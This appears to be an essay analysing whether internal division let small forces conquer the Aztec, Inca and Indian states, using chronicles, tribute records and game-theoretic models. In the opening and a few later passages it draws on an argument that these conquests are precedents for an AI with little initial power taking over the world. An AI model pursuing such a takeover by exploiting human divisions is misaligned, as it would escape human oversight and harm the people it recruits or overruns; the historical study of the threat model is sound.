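# Political division and conquest by small forces: Mexico, Peru, India and the present world

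## The question, the three conquests and the kinds of division

Between 1519 and 1818 Europeans overthrew the Aztec empire in central Mexico, the Inca empire in the Andes and most of the states that had divided India among themselves as the Mughal empire weakened. The invaders brought few soldiers of their own, and the people they invaded were already at odds. The Aztec capital had subjects and neighbours who hated it, brothers were fighting over the Inca throne, and governors had turned Mughal provinces into kingdoms. A common explanation of the conquests claims that small invading forces won only where states were already divided.

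The claim also matters for the present. If it is right, internal division is what a state should worry about when an outside power appears, meaning an actor that enters a political system it was not part of. Some people concerned with artificial intelligence have gone back to the conquests for this reason. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the examples of two Spanish commanders and a Portuguese one to argue that it is more plausible than people tend to think that an AI starting with very little power could take over the world.

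Peru is the usual illustration of the puzzle. On 16 November 1532 Francisco Pizarro had 168 men in the Inca town of Cajamarca. The army of Atahualpa, who had just won a war for the Inca throne, was outside the town. PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel* popularized a figure of 80,000 for that army, while one of Pizarro's own party estimated more than 30,000. By evening Pizarro held Atahualpa prisoner. Even by the lower estimate, the Spanish force was little more than half of one per cent the size of the Inca army.

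A small-force conquest is the overthrow of a state by invaders whose own troops are a few per cent or less of the defenders' strength. This count excludes local allies, meaning people of the invaded region who fight for, supply or finance the invader, whether as partners or for pay. Including them often makes the forces look much less unequal.

The Cajamarca numbers are also misleading because they make an ambush look like a battle. Philip Hoffman, an economic historian, wrote in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World* that Pizarro's men crushed an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, described an ambush of a largely unarmed procession. Atahualpa had come to confirm an agreement, without the core of his veterans. The Spaniards, who had offered him military help the day before, hid their horsemen in the buildings around the square. Covey's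 account is the safer one to rely on, because he is an archaeologist of the Incas who works from the eyewitness accounts. He adds that the Spaniards thought they had taken a noble hostage for ransom, as Spanish forces had done with the king of France seven years earlier, not that they had conquered an empire. So surprise explains most of that one day. It is harder to explain how so few invaders survived the following months, and how they and their successors kept winning until no Inca state remained.

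### Three versions of the claim

The claim that "small invaders won only where states were already divided" can mean that division was necessary, so no small-force conquest succeeds without it. People also confuse this with the claim that division was sufficient, which would mean that any small invader who attacks a divided state will win. The most modest version is that division raised the odds of conquest, though a united state may still fall and a divided one may hold.

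Division might be necessary for a small force to conquer a state, sufficient for it, or something that raises the odds, and each claim needs different evidence. One united state that fell to a small force would disprove necessity, and one divided state that beat such a force off would disprove sufficiency. A single counterexample can't disprove the claim about odds, which has to be tested by counting many cases. Even if division is necessary, that explains little if nearly every state is divided at nearly all times.

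Popular accounts tend to shift between the versions. Cartwright (2016), in *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire*, called the Incas "ripe for the taking" because they had poorly integrated the peoples they conquered, fought a civil war and suffered an epidemic. That sounds close to a claim of sufficiency, but he also credits superior weapons and tactics, and local help.

Kokotajlo took the other side. He first claimed that small forces with a modest edge in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer large regions. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. His best case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without help from plague or civil war.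 But he also writes that Afonso often exploited local conflicts to win allies, and that those allies were crucial. Afonso is therefore a counterexample to the claim that division is necessary only if quarrels between neighbouring states don't count as division. Afonso also sought ports and left the large empires in place, so his campaign was not a small-force conquest in the strict sense.

### Tribute, succession and break-up

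Division covers three conditions that have little in common beyond the opening they may give an invader.

Tributary resentment is the hostility of subject or encircled peoples towards an empire that takes tribute from them or makes war on them. It can last for generations, so an invader who wants to use it has no particular need to hurry. Aztec territory surrounded Tlaxcala, a confederacy in central Mexico, and the two had been fighting on and off since the fifteenth century. A Tlaxcalan who met the Spaniards in 1519 could have had a grandfather who fought the Aztecs. According to *The Conquest of the Mainland*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, the Aztec demand for captives to sacrifice contributed to this hostility.

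A succession war, an armed conflict between claimants to one throne, gives an outside force an opening that lasts only years. The Inca war between the half-brothers Huascar and Atahualpa ran from about 1529 to 1532. Ten years before Cajamarca, Pizarro would have found the empire under one ruler, their father Huayna Capac. It is less clear when such an opening closes. Atahualpa's generals had already beaten Huascar when the Spaniards reached Cajamarca, and historians disagree, according to University of Warwick notes, about whether Pizarro met a weakened and divided empire or a recent victor with a seasoned army. Covey's details favour the first reading. Pizarro knew before he arrived that Huascar was the acknowledged Inca. The losing side still had candidates for the throne after the war ended, and once Atahualpa's men had murdered Huascar, Pizarro began building alliances with other would-be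 rulers while Atahualpa was in captivity.

Fragmentation is the break-up of an empire into states that act independently, even if they still profess allegiance to it. It increases the number of states an invader has to deal with. In eighteenth-century India, the rulers of Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad, all former Mughal provinces, still professed loyalty to the emperor in Delhi but ran their own armies and treasuries. Historians call these successor states.

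Fragmentation does not always make a region weak. In Caltech's interview *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, Hoffman argues that Europe became good at gunpowder warfare because its states were small, close together and constantly at war, and their rulers could tax heavily and copy each other's improvements. India also had constant wars between states of similar size, according to *Insight Turkey*'s review of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World* (2017), but Hoffman argues that Indian states spent too little on their armies to get the same result. If he is right, a fragmented region can produce conquerors or be conquered, and the number of states alone does little to determine which.

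Mexico is more accurately described as a divided region than as a divided state. Tlaxcala had never been part of the Aztec state, so "division" here does not mean that a whole came apart. The historian Matthew Restall, whose argument the Warwick notes summarise, holds that native peoples did not see themselves as one group and saw the war as a local one. Yet Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". A war between Tlaxcala and the Aztec capital is a civil war only if both sides are grouped together as "the Indians", as Spanish writers grouped them.

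### The three conquests in outline

In Mexico, Moctezuma II ruled the Aztec empire from Tenochtitlan, an island city of hundreds of thousands of people. Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba against the wishes of its governor, landed in April 1519 and recruited allies on his way inland, above all the Tlaxcalans. He entered the capital as a guest that November. According to the traditional story, he then took Moctezuma captive, though many historians doubt the Spanish account. In June 1520 Aztec warriors drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Smallpox struck the city that autumn. Cortés came back with a large allied army, and Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521.

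In Peru, Pizarro collected a vast ransom in gold and silver for Atahualpa, executed him anyway in 1533, and replaced him with an Inca prince. The Spaniards took the capital, Cuzco, that November and continued to govern through Inca rulers they chose. One of these, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cuzco for ten months. He failed to retake it but founded a smaller Inca state at Vilcabamba, which lasted until 1572.

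India fell much more slowly, to the English East India Company, a trading corporation with its own troops. The Company fought the Mughal empire in the 1680s and lost. After the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, his provinces gradually became independent. In 1757 the Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. It went on to acquire Bengal's taxes and then beat its remaining rivals over the next half century, and by 1818 no Indian power could match it. Most of its soldiers were sepoys, Indians whom the Company trained and paid.

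| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1502 | Mexico | Moctezuma II takes the Aztec throne |
| April 1519 | Mexico | Cortés lands on the Gulf coast |
| 8 November 1519 | Mexico | Cortés enters Tenochtitlan |
| 30 June 1520 | Mexico | Aztec warriors kill about half the Spaniards as they flee the city |
| September–December 1520 | Mexico | Smallpox devastates Tenochtitlan and kills its new ruler, Cuitláhuac |
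| 13 August 1521 | Mexico | Cortés and his allies take the city |
| c. 1529–1532 | Peru | Huascar and Atahualpa fight for the Inca throne |
| 16 November 1532 | Peru | Pizarro seizes Atahualpa at Cajamarca |
| July 1533 | Peru | The Spaniards execute Atahualpa |
| November 1533 | Peru | The Spaniards and their allies take Cuzco |
| May 1536–March 1537 | Peru | Manco Inca besieges Cuzco and fails |
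| 1572 | Peru | The Spaniards destroy the Inca state at Vilcabamba |
| 1686–1690 | India | The Company fights the Mughal empire and loses |
| 1707 | India | Aurangzeb dies |
| 1757 | India | The Company wins at Plassey |
| 1765 | India | The Mughal emperor grants the Company the revenues of Bengal |
| 1799 | India | The Company and its allies defeat Mysore, in the south |
| 1818 | India | The Company defeats the Marathas, the last large rival |

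### Rival explanations

Most popular accounts put weapons and horses first. Steel had no match in an open fight, but according to the Warwick notes, Cortés had only thirteen muskets, and his opponents soon learned how to deal with horses. Disease killed enormous numbers in the Americas, where people had no earlier exposure to smallpox, but Hoffman points out that it cannot explain the conquest of India, whose people had the same immunity as Europeans. Another explanation is that the invaders had better judgement about whom to befriend, whom to betray and when to seize a ruler, which Kokotajlo attributes to practice in earlier conquests. Hoffman sees finance as the deeper cause, because rulers who could raise more money for war fought more and learned faster. Luck also played a part, since Pizarro could not have planned to arrive just as a civil war was ending.

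The historian John Elliott, whom the Warwick notes quote, gave an explanation that conflicts with the claim about division. He thought the Aztec and Inca empires fell with relative ease because they were centrally organised and depended on a single ruler. Many smaller and looser native societies held out longer. On this view, an invader who captured the centre could govern the rest through the existing administration. Both views can be right if an empire depends on one ruler and whoever holds that position has many enemies.

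Some of these causes work through division, so their effects cannot simply be added up. Disease can kill a ruler and start a succession war. Many historians say that in Peru an epidemic killed Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and that the surviving sons then fought. Hoffman reports doubts that smallpox could have reached the Incas before Pizarro did, but another illness would have had the same political effect. It therefore makes little sense to assign separate shares of the Inca defeat to disease and civil war. In Mexico, smallpox killed Cuitláhuac within months of his election and left an untried successor to face the siege. It also killed leaders among Cortés's allies, which helped him because he could replace them with men loyal to him.

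The invaders also created divisions. Pizarro caused new quarrels over the throne by killing one Inca and choosing the next. The claim being tested is about states that were *already* divided, so only quarrels that began before the invasion count as evidence for it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why division would help a small invader and when it would not, but it cannot show that any real conquest happened that way.

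The records of the three conquests are the sources closest to the events, but they reflect the interests of the people who made them. Covey traces the retellings of Cajamarca. The artist who made the first printed picture, in 1534, knew nothing of Peru and drew a European castle with almost naked Incas. Spanish writers of the 1600s treated Pizarro's survival as a miracle. By the 1700s the Spanish crown found it useful to regard Atahualpa, a rebel with no lawful claim to the throne, as a sovereign whose heir was Charles V. Native accounts have problems too, because most date from decades after the war and the survivors wrote them during a demographic collapse. Records like these can show who fought beside whom, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened if the allies had stayed at home.

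An observer can identify a succession war before any invader lands, because it has dates and battles, but resentment mostly stays invisible until people act on it. Often the best proof that a people resented its overlord is that it joined the invader. It is circular to infer the division from the alliance in hindsight and then use the division to explain the alliance. Evidence from before the invasion, such as tribute lists or earlier revolts, is therefore more useful.

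The three conquests all succeeded against divided opponents, so they cannot show which version of the claim is right. Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by noting that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that he chose easy victims, but it leaves out the small expeditions that failed elsewhere. Comparisons with other states can include those failures, along with any states that fell despite being united. Such comparisons are difficult, however, because the states differ in much besides division.

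Statistical studies can estimate whether divided states lose more often, which is needed to test the claim about odds. However, researchers must code division consistently across centuries, which is easier for a disputed throne than for a grudge, and most of the cases are wars between ordinary neighbours. Arguments about the present rely on analogy, which can help identify places where an outside power might find allies today, but three early modern conquests don't provide a usable estimate of its chance of winning.

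## Why division should help a small invader: theory

A small invader has too few soldiers to defeat a large state and, if it wins anyway, too few to govern it. Division can strengthen the invader, weaken the defenders, or do both.

When a subject people changes sides, the empire loses its warriors and the invader gains them, so each warrior who defects shifts the difference in numbers between the two armies by two. Defectors also bring food, porters and guides, which an army that has just come ashore badly needs.

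Other subjects may wait. A province that resents its overlord but doesn't trust the newcomer can keep its men at home until it sees who is winning, and the invader benefits without promising anything. Once a winner seems likely, the provinces that waited have a reason to join him, either for a share of the spoils or to avoid punishment. Political scientists call this bandwagoning. Because of it, an early victory can bring the invader allies who matter far more than the ground he gains.

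A civil war weakens a state before an invader arrives by killing soldiers, using up stores and leaving the winner with hostile provinces to guard. But it also trains armies, and once it ends the state has one ruler again. Historians can therefore disagree about how weak Atahualpa was in 1532.

A claimant who is losing a war of succession may ask a foreigner for help. Officials who would never obey the foreigner may obey a royal claimant he supports, so the foreigner gains part of the state's administration along with the claimant's troops.

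Neighbouring states may also fail to balance, that is, to join together against the strongest or most threatening power. A few hundred strangers rarely look like the greatest threat in a region. A ruler whose neighbour raided him last year has good reason to fear that neighbour more, and he may not see that the invaders are the greater danger until the neighbour has fallen.

### A worked example

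A simple formula shows how much these effects could matter. Suppose the invader's side has strength x, the defenders have strength y, and the invader's chance of victory is x²/(x² + y²). The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any of the three conquests. The invader has a strength of 15, which is much higher than its headcount because it includes generous credit for its weapons. The empire's core has a strength of 100, and its subject peoples can add another 80.

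If the whole empire fights together, the invader has a strength of 15 against 180 and about a 0.7 per cent chance of winning. If subjects with a strength of 60 defect to the invader and the other 20 stay neutral, the invader's side has 75 against 100, and its chance rises to 36 per cent. If a civil war has also cut the core's strength from 100 to 60, the chance is 61 per cent.

Most of the change comes from defection. If all 80 subjects stayed neutral, the invader would face the core with only its own 15 and have about a 2 per cent chance of winning, or 6 per cent after a civil war. Neutrality and exhaustion therefore help an invader with allies much more than one without them.

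In this example, the invader's own soldiers raise the chance of winning by only about ten percentage points in either case. Without them, the 60 defectors would have had a 26 per cent chance against the intact core and a 50 per cent chance after the civil war. With these numbers, the war looks as much like a revolt with foreign help as a foreign conquest.

Squaring the strengths is an arbitrary choice, and other exponents give different results. With an exponent of 1, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. As the exponent rises, the stronger side wins more reliably.

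| Situation | Strengths | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 | Exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invader against the united empire | 15 against 180 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 60 subjects defect and 20 stay neutral | 75 against 100 | 43% | 36% | 24% |
| The same, after a civil war in the core | 75 against 60 | 56% | 61% | 71% |
| Defectors without the invader | 60 against 100 | 38% | 26% | 11% |
| Defectors without the invader, after a civil war | 60 against 60 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

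Division helps the invader at every exponent, but the exponent affects whether the invader needs it to win. If the exponent is 1, a lone invader beats a united empire about once in thirteen attempts, so a long enough list of expeditions should include a few such victories. If it is 4, such victories would almost never happen. The claim that small forces won *only* against divided states therefore depends partly on how much luck there is in war.

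### What the invader adds besides numbers

The 26 per cent figure assumes that the defectors would have fought together without the invader, which they might not have done. Suppose instead that they are three peoples, each with a strength of 20, who attack the empire separately, and that the core recovers fully between wars. Each has a chance of just under 4 per cent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11 per cent. An invader who brings all three into the field at once raises the chance of success to 36 per cent. About 15 points of the gain come from fighting together and about 10 from the invader's strength.

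A stranger may be better placed to lead the revolt than any of the three. Each of them has to worry that a neighbour who leads it will become the next overlord. A small band of foreigners with no land nearby can look safer, at least at the start.

The invader may also bring weapons, animals or tactics that are new to the defenders. If these double its strength from 15 to 30, its chance against the united empire rises from 0.7 to 2.7 per cent, which is still very low. With the 60 defectors on its side and the rest neutral, the same doubling raises its chance from 36 to 45 per cent. Better weapons therefore help an invader more when it already has allies, and evidence that steel and horses mattered does not show that division was unimportant.

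The formula leaves out the shock of capturing a ruler, as Pizarro did at Cajamarca. Such a capture can stop an army from fighting without reducing its numbers. An invader needs no local allies to do this, so it is an alternative to division as an explanation for conquest by small forces.

### Why the defenders do not unite

In the example, the united empire almost always wins, so its subjects and neighbours could keep the newcomer out by uniting. In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) used two standard games to distinguish the ways an adversary prevents this. They argued that "divide and conquer" loosely describes several related mechanisms that differ in their details.

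One of the games is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Two rulers facing an invader are in the same position if each gets 3 when both fight, 0 when he fights alone, and 2 when he stays at home. Fighting is then worthwhile for a ruler only if he thinks the chance that the other will fight is more than two-thirds. If the invader offers a bribe that raises the value of staying at home to 2.5, that threshold rises to five-sixths. The invader can also spread doubt, for example by letting each ruler hear that the other is negotiating.

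The other game is the prisoners' dilemma, in which each ruler does better by leaving the fighting to his neighbour, whatever the neighbour does. Rulers who expect to face this choice repeatedly can still cooperate, because one who shirks today can expect no help tomorrow. An invader can end this cooperation by offering a large enough immediate reward for deserting. Posner and colleagues write that both games involve a tension between the social value of cooperation and private incentives for safety and short-run gains.

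The stag hunt is the weaker of the two explanations. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon thought it far-fetched that a small number of states would miss the better outcome of a stag hunt if coordination were their only problem, because they could talk to each other. He was writing about states that might attack each other out of fear, but his objection applies here too, because rulers in the same region could send envoys. If they talked and still did not unite, they must have had some reason to distrust what they heard.

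Fearon also gave a reason why repetition may not help. He imagined two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live side by side, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal later, because the victim would be dead. Similarly, a kingdom that marches out to help its neighbour and is left to face the enemy alone may not survive to punish the neighbour.

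An empire may have made this distrust worse. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) models how rulers who plunder their own countries stay in power when their subjects could remove them by acting together. In the model, a ruler can keep his subjects from cooperating where institutions are weak, for instance by punishing the first group to propose a revolt and giving its property to the group whose help it needs. This describes an emperor better than an invader who has just landed, because the ruler in the model already holds power. But an emperor who has taught his subjects to distrust each other will find it hard to unite them when he needs them, and an outsider can become an ally whom he doesn't control.

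Even without such a ruler, states may not balance against a threat. Most familiar examples of balancing are European, such as the coalitions against Napoleon. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tested the theory against the historical record outside Europe. Balancing has failed in several well-known cases. Qin conquered its six rivals and unified China in 221 BC, and Rome absorbed the many small states of Spain, Gaul and Greece. Both were large powers by the time they finished, and their rivals had generations to recognise the threat. A small newcomer gives its neighbours less warning and less reason for alarm.

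### Why an ally cannot rely on the invader

A people that joins an invader has to judge how the invader will behave after winning. The invader may promise land, freedom from tribute or a share of power, but once the old empire has gone, nobody can make it keep its word. Fearon called this a commitment problem and used it to explain why states fight wars even though a settlement would leave both sides better off.

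His model has a rising state and a declining one, which divide a prize worth 1 every year. The rising state makes a demand each year, and the declining state can accept it or go to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. Next year the rising state will be stronger, so it will demand more, and it cannot bind itself now to ask for less. The declining state should therefore attack at once if

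δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance next year and ever after, c is what a war costs the declining state, and δ is how much next year's prize is worth compared with this year's.

Fearon had rival states in mind, but the model also fits an invader and its ally. Suppose the invader has a 10 per cent chance of defeating its ally today and will have a 70 per cent chance once the empire has fallen. Let δ be 0.9, and let the ally's losses from a war be 2, the value of the whole prize for two years. After the empire falls, the invader can demand nine-tenths of the prize every year, and the ally will accept because a war would leave it no better off. Even if the invader hands over the entire prize in the first year, the ally can expect a total of only 1.9. If it attacks the invader today, it can expect 7. In Fearon's account, the ally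 should attack because of the peace terms it would have to accept later, even though it does not expect the invader ever to attack it.

The model leaves out the empire, so it doesn't explain why real allies kept fighting beside the invader. An ally that destroys the newcomers has to face its old enemy alone, and if the empire would also leave it a tenth of the prize, it gains nothing by turning on them. The emperor also has a commitment problem, because he can offer to end tribute or lift a blockade while the invader is nearby but has no reason to keep that promise afterwards. His neighbours must choose between his promise and the invader's, and nobody can enforce either. They have reason to trust the emperor less, because he has a long record of hostility and the invader has no local record. The invader's small numbers may even reassure its allies, who can tell themselves that they will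 be able to deal with it later.

That calculation can go wrong if the invader grows faster than its allies expect. Fearon noted that a rising state can calm its rivals by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers did when they "compensated" each other for territorial gains. A careful ally would therefore ask for towns, revenue or hostages before the victory, while the invader still needed its help. It would also be wary of making small concessions. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because its leaders believed that Stalin would use them to press for more. A ruler who lets foreign traders fortify a harbour similarly risks helping them to demand more.

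Ignorance can produce similar results without any division. Fearon's other main explanation of war is that states know things about their own strength that they cannot or will not reveal. Russian leaders made no concessions to Japan before the war of 1904 partly because they underestimated Japan's untested army, and the Japanese could not correct them without revealing their plans. A united state could underestimate a small invader in the same way and let it come too close.

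### Machiavelli on entering and holding a state

Niccolò Machiavelli saw that division could also work against an invader. In the fourth chapter of *The Prince*, written a few years before Cortés sailed, he asked why the Persian empire did not rebel against Alexander the Great's successors, even though Alexander had conquered it in a few years and then died.

Machiavelli divided states into two types. In the Ottoman empire, one lord ruled through servants whom he appointed and moved as he liked. In France, the king ruled among barons who had inherited their lands and whose subjects were loyal to them. Machiavelli argued that an invader can easily enter a kingdom like France because some baron is always discontented and will open the way. But Ottoman officials owe everything to their master, and if one did change sides, the people would not follow him. An attacker will therefore find the empire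 united and must depend on his own strength.

After the victory, a centralised state is easier to hold than a kingdom of barons. Once the conqueror has destroyed its army and killed the ruling family, nobody is left whom the people would follow against him. In a kingdom of barons, he has to deal with both the lords he defeated and those who helped him, and he can neither satisfy nor kill them all. Machiavelli put Persia in the first group and Spain, Gaul and Greece in the second, where rebellions against Rome continued for as long as people remembered their old principalities.

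Machiavelli's argument supports the claim that division was necessary, at least for the initial invasion. If an attacker on a united, centralised state must rely on his own strength, a small force should fail. But the argument also implies that division protects a country in the long run, because no single victory ends the war and any ally may rebel. That would fit John Elliott's observation that looser native societies held out longer. Both thought a centralised state was easy to govern once conquered, but Machiavelli thought it was hard to conquer, while Elliott thought it was easy.

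A succession war may explain how both could be right. In Machiavelli's centralised state, only the ruling family has a following of its own. If its members fight each other, an invader can enter with the help of one prince and then govern through officials used to obeying a prince. Such a state would be as easy to enter as France and as easy to hold as the Ottoman empire, provided the conqueror could control or eliminate the remaining heirs. Machiavelli did not discuss this case, although he remarked that Alexander's successors had no serious trouble except from their own quarrels.

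His evidence is thin. He sorts a handful of examples into types after the fact, and Alexander's army was not a small force. He also concludes that how easy a conquered state is to keep depends on its structure, not on the conqueror's ability. That is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's emphasis on the cunning and experience of the Spanish commanders.

The political scientist Brenton Kenkel reached a related result with a different model, in a working paper that the blog Duck of Minerva summarised. In his model, a conqueror demands tribute from several groups, and each group divides its effort between producing, resisting him and fighting the others. When the groups fight each other they resist less, so the conqueror can take a larger share, but they also produce less. A conqueror who finds a divided population should exploit its quarrels, but he would generally be better off if it were united,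 because the lost production outweighs his larger share. The exception is a country with rich natural resources and unproductive groups, where fighting destroys little that he wants.

Kenkel's model assumes the conqueror is already in charge, so it doesn't explain how a small force gets that far. Together with Machiavelli's argument, it suggests that an invader needs division to win, but that his interest in it should fade after the victory, when he needs order so that people will work and pay.

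### Ties between the invader and local elites

An invader gains little from discontented barons if he does not know who they are. In *Networks of Domination* (2014), Paul MacDonald argued that European conquests in the nineteenth century depended less on military superiority than on social conditions, and that Europeans did best where they could recruit local collaborators and exploit divisions among the elite.

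Political division and an invader's ability to exploit it are separate requirements. An outsider may be unable to profit from even a bitterly divided society because he doesn't speak the language, has no credit with the bankers and cannot tell a serious offer from a trap. Trade, marriage or earlier service as hired soldiers can give him the contacts he lacks. The need for such contacts could explain why some divided states beat off small invaders, which the claim that division alone is sufficient cannot explain.

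MacDonald devotes a chapter to India, which the theory seems to fit best. The East India Company had traded there for about a century and a half before Plassey. Cortés and Pizarro had no such history with the people they attacked, so if ties mattered in Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards must have formed them within months.

### What the records can test

Several of these theories predict that a small force will win with local help, so that outcome alone is not enough to tell them apart. The theories differ on when local allies join, what they ask for and what they do afterwards.

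If resentment drove the allies, they should have joined before the invader had won much and stayed after he lost. Allies who were only backing the likely winner should have waited for a victory and left after a defeat. The Aztec victory of June 1520 is a good test because it gave that second kind of ally strong reason to abandon Cortés. If resentment was the motive, signs of it should also appear in evidence from before the landing.

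If civil war exhausted the defenders, there should be signs such as missing veterans, empty storehouses or garrisons tied down in conquered provinces. If a ruler still had a large and experienced army when the invader arrived, the war over the succession must have helped the invader in some other way, most likely by providing rival claimants. The records should then include claimants who sought out the invader or accepted his support.

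If states failed to balance against an invader because they feared local rivals, there should be records of neighbours refusing appeals for help, and those that refused should mostly have fought the state asking in recent years. If the neighbours had no quarrel with that state and took the newcomers for a minor nuisance, ignorance of the threat is the better explanation.

Allies who understood the commitment problem should have bargained for guarantees in advance. If they asked for little and complained only later, they probably expected to remain the stronger party.

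Machiavelli's argument is about the years after the victory. If he was right, the conqueror should have faced repeated revolts, some led by his former allies, in places where local lords had their own followings. Where one ruler had governed through appointed officials, resistance should have come mainly from surviving members of the ruling family and ended with them.

If MacDonald is right, an invader's success should have grown as he gained local contacts, and conquests should have followed new sources of recruits and credit more closely than new weapons. An expedition that won its decisive battles with few allies and no local backers would be evidence against his view and for explanations based on weapons, surprise or luck.

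## Mexico, 1519–1521: tribute records, chronicles and indigenous petitions

The Aztec empire, or Triple Alliance, began in 1430 as an alliance of three cities in the Basin of Mexico: Texcoco, Tlacopan and Tenochtitlan, whose people called themselves the Mexica. Over the next ninety years, the alliance defeated more than 300 city-states. Nahuatl speakers, known as Nahuas, called a city-state an altepetl. Each altepetl had its own ruling family, lands and patron god, and the alliance usually left all of these in place. *Late Postclassic Mesoamerican Trade Networks and Imperial Expansion* (Berdan 2019) reports that a defeated lord could normally keep his throne as long as he paid tribute, sent warriors when asked and did not rebel.

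*Aztec Imperial Strategies* (Berdan, Blanton and colleagues 1996) divides the empire outside the Basin into tributary and strategic provinces. Tributary provinces owed fixed goods at fixed times. Nahua scribes listed 38 of them in the Codex Mendoza, a picture book they painted for the Spaniards about twenty years after the conquest. Strategic provinces lay mostly on hostile borders or trade routes and gave "gifts" and military help instead. Garrisons were few, and *Archaeology and the Aztec empire* (Smith and Berdan 1992) notes that these garrisons mainly held the frontier. In most provinces the only Aztec officials were tribute collectors.

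This was closer to Machiavelli's France than to his Ottoman empire, because a lord who still had his own throne and warriors could bring his whole altepetl over to an invader's side. It also counts against John Elliott's explanation, since there was no provincial administration that an invader could take over by seizing the ruler. Cortés claimed to have taken Moctezuma prisoner in November 1519, but he had lost Tenochtitlan by the following July.

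### How heavy the tribute was

Coayxtlahuacan was a province of eleven towns in what is now Oaxaca. According to Wikimedia Commons' description of its page in the Codex Mendoza, the towns owed 400 quilted cloaks, 400 cloaks with red and white stripes, 400 with black and white stripes, 400 loincloths and 400 sets of women's tunics and skirts every six months. That makes 4,000 items or sets of clothing a year. The true number may be much higher, because Spanish notes in the codex measure cloth in loads, and some scholars take a load to be twenty pieces.

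The demands also grew. When the Aztecs conquered the province in the mid-fifteenth century, Berdan writes, they took cloaks, cotton, chilli, salt and dyes. By the early sixteenth century they wanted decorated clothing, feathered warrior costumes, gold dust, strings of greenstone and quetzal feathers. Highland provinces had to buy such feathers from the tropics.

To find the effects of tribute, Michael Smith excavated 44 houses at two rural sites in Cuauhnahuac, a province just south of the Basin, and compared what people owned before and after the Aztecs conquered it around 1438. Smith and Berdan reported more cotton spinning, new farming terraces and a lower standard of living under Aztec rule, for the local nobles as well as the commoners. The population was growing by about 1 per cent a year on poor land, so they suspected that the cause was a local crisis that the conquest had made worse.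 Cuauhnahuac did not rebel in support of Cortés, who had to take its main town by force in April 1521.

Revolts are better evidence of resentment than poverty is. Berdan found that subjects rebelled fairly often, mostly when they sensed weakness, such as when the throne was vacant or an Aztec army had lost a battle. The Alliance usually crushed these revolts and raised the rebels' tribute. By 1519, many lords had a grievance and a habit of waiting for the right moment to rebel. Commoners may have felt differently, because their tribute went through one hierarchy while the lords dealt with the imperial rulers through another (Hicks 2010, *Subject States and Tribute Provinces*).

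### Subjects, enemies and a partner

Popular accounts often describe Cortés's allies as resentful subjects of the Aztec empire. This is true of Cempoala, a Totonac city on the Gulf coast that paid tribute to Tenochtitlan and whose ruler complained to the Spaniards about Aztec demands soon after they landed. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier in the expedition, wrote decades later in his *True History* that Cortés persuaded the Totonacs to arrest Moctezuma's tribute collectors, then secretly released two of them with a friendly message for Moctezuma. Cortés turned an existing grievance into open revolt, and Cempoala then needed his protection.

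Tlaxcala was an independent enemy of the Mexica, who explained their failure to conquer it by calling the fighting "flower wars", fought for honour and captives instead of territory. Berdan considers this explanation propaganda to excuse defeats. Tlaxcala also kept trying to stir up revolts in nearby towns under Aztec rule, so there is evidence of its hostility apart from its later alliance with Cortés.

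The Tlaxcalans told the Spaniards that an Aztec blockade had left them without salt or cotton. Smith and Berdan noted, however, that archaeologists have found Aztec pottery in Tlaxcala. Some of it may be older than the blockade, but Berdan also thinks that small traders could usually cross hostile borders, while the great merchants, who also served as spies, risked robbery and murder. The blockade was probably effective against luxuries but only partly effective against other goods.

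Texcoco was one of the three ruling cities of the Alliance. When its king Nezahualpilli died in 1515, Moctezuma supported one son, Cacama, for the throne. Another son, Ixtlilxochitl, rebelled and held the north of the kingdom. Because this succession dispute began four years before Cortés landed, it is the nearest Mexican equivalent to the Inca war between brothers, though it divided Texcoco and did not affect the succession in Tenochtitlan.

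Chalco, in the south-east of the Basin, resisted the Mexica stubbornly before they subdued it in the 1460s. Its lords complained about tribute when Cortés passed through on his way to the capital in 1519, but they did not fight for him until early 1521. Díaz wrote that Chalco's ruler, dying of smallpox, had told his sons to seek Cortés out.

| People | Position before 1519 | When they joined Cortés | What had just happened |
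|---|---|---|---|
| Cempoala | Tributary | Summer 1519 | The Spaniards had not yet fought the Aztecs |
| Tlaxcala | Unconquered enemy | September 1519 | The Spaniards had survived Tlaxcala's attacks |
| Texcoco | Ruling partner, split since 1515 | From 31 December 1520 | Cortés had beaten Aztec allies to the east, and smallpox had struck |
| Chalco | Tributary | Early 1521 | Cortés had occupied Texcoco |
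| Xochimilco, Iztapalapa and other lakeside towns | Close subjects of Tenochtitlan | June 1521 | Spanish ships controlled the lake |

Cempoala and Tlaxcala are the best evidence that an opening already existed, because only they joined Cortés before he had shown that he could hurt the empire. Chalco's grievance was just as old, but it joined later, when it may just as well have been siding with the apparent winner. The lakeside towns waited until Tenochtitlan was under siege, so their choice is weak evidence of what they had thought of the city in 1519.

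### From the landing to the siege

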